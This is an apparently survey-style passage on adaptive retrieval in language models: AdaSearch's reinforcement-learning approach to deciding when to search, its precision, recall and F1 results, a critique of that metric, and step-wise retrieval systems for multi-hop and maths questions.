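Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, train the decision itself by reinforcement learning. Giving a model a search engine and rewarding it only for right answers teaches it to search nearly every time. Subtracting a little reward for each search can teach it to skip searches that it needs. AdaSearch therefore trains answering and deciding separately:

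1. The model practises answering each question both from memory and with a search engine. It gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. The trained model answers each training question several times from memory. If at least half of the answers are right, the question gets the label "yes", meaning that memory is enough. Otherwise, it gets the label "no".
3. The model learns to reason about whether it knows the answer and then output "yes" or "no". It gets a reward of 1 for matching the label.
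4. In use, the model makes this decision first, then starts afresh with a prompt that either tells it to answer from memory or allows it to search.

The labels depend on what this particular model can answer, not on the type of question. But the model reasons before deciding whether to search and may try to answer the question in the process, so the decision isn't made entirely in advance.

Lin and colleagues score decisions with an F1 that treats "search not needed" as the positive case. It combines precision, the share of skipped searches where the model could answer from memory, with recall, the share of answerable questions where it skipped the search:

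F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B, averaged over seven datasets:

| Training | Right answers | Precision | Recall | Decision F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers, with a search engine | 40.7% | 47.3% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Right answers, minus 0.05 for each search | 36.2% | 41.4% | 79.0% | 53.4 |
| AdaSearch | 39.0% | 53.0% | 71.4% | 60.6 |

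AdaSearch made 34 to 38% fewer searches than the model trained only for right answers, but its accuracy was 1.7 points lower, or 2.1 points lower on Qwen2.5 3B. That is worthwhile if searches are expensive, but the decisions about when to search are still unreliable. When Llama skipped a search, it could answer from memory only 53% of the time. It would have answered some of the other questions wrong even with a search, since the model that searched nearly every time got fewer than half right.

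The F1 also exaggerates some differences. A model that always searches scores 0 by definition, however useful its searches are. For a model trained to answer without a search engine, Lin and colleagues report an F1 of 29.6, the same as its accuracy. But because it never searches, its recall is 100%, and applying the F1 formula to each dataset gives an average of about 44. AdaSearch still scores higher, but by about 17 points instead of 31.

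### When the missing fact appears midway

All these numbers come from classifying each question as a whole as needing a search or not. But a question like "Who was the US president when the inventor of the telephone was born?", an example from Su and colleagues, may need a search for only part of the answer. A model may know that Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone, but not that he was born in 1847. It has to name Bell before it can search for his birth year, and it needs that year to look up the president.

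A decision at the start can still be useful. Adaptive-RAG can recognise from the wording that the question takes several steps and choose the route that alternates between searching and reasoning, without knowing which fact will be missing. AdaSearch also allows up to three searches after its initial decision. But if it decides at the start that memory is enough, it can't switch to searching when it reaches Bell's birth year.

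Other systems decide at every step whether to search. *APEX-Searcher* (2026) divides a question into subtasks and, before each one, prompts the model to judge whether it can answer with what it has found so far, then to answer or retrieve accordingly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a system retrieves a few passages, reasons about them, and decides whether to search again.

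The comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggests that being able to search more than once matters more than choosing when to search. IRCoT, which searches after each reasoning step until it reaches an answer, got 45.4% right on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Adaptive-RAG had the same accuracy, and DRAGIN, which scored below chance at recognising what the model knew, had nearly the same. But IRCoT searched 4.4 times per question, more than either of them, so better timing could still reduce the number of searches.

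There is less evidence about mathematics, where a model may need to look up a theorem halfway through a derivation. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model that could retrieve did so on only 92 of 1,319 GSM8K problems. Its accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.2%, although few of its retrievals were useful. The paper attributes the gain to the reflection involved in deciding whether to search, and finds that not searching was a good sign that the answer was right.

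Checking at each step doesn't catch incorrect facts that a model recalls with high confidence, and one such error can make later steps wrong too. If a model confidently gives Bell's birth year as 1867, nothing prompts it to search for the date. It then names Andrew Johnson instead of James K. Polk as the president when Bell was born, even if it correctly looks up who was president in 1867.
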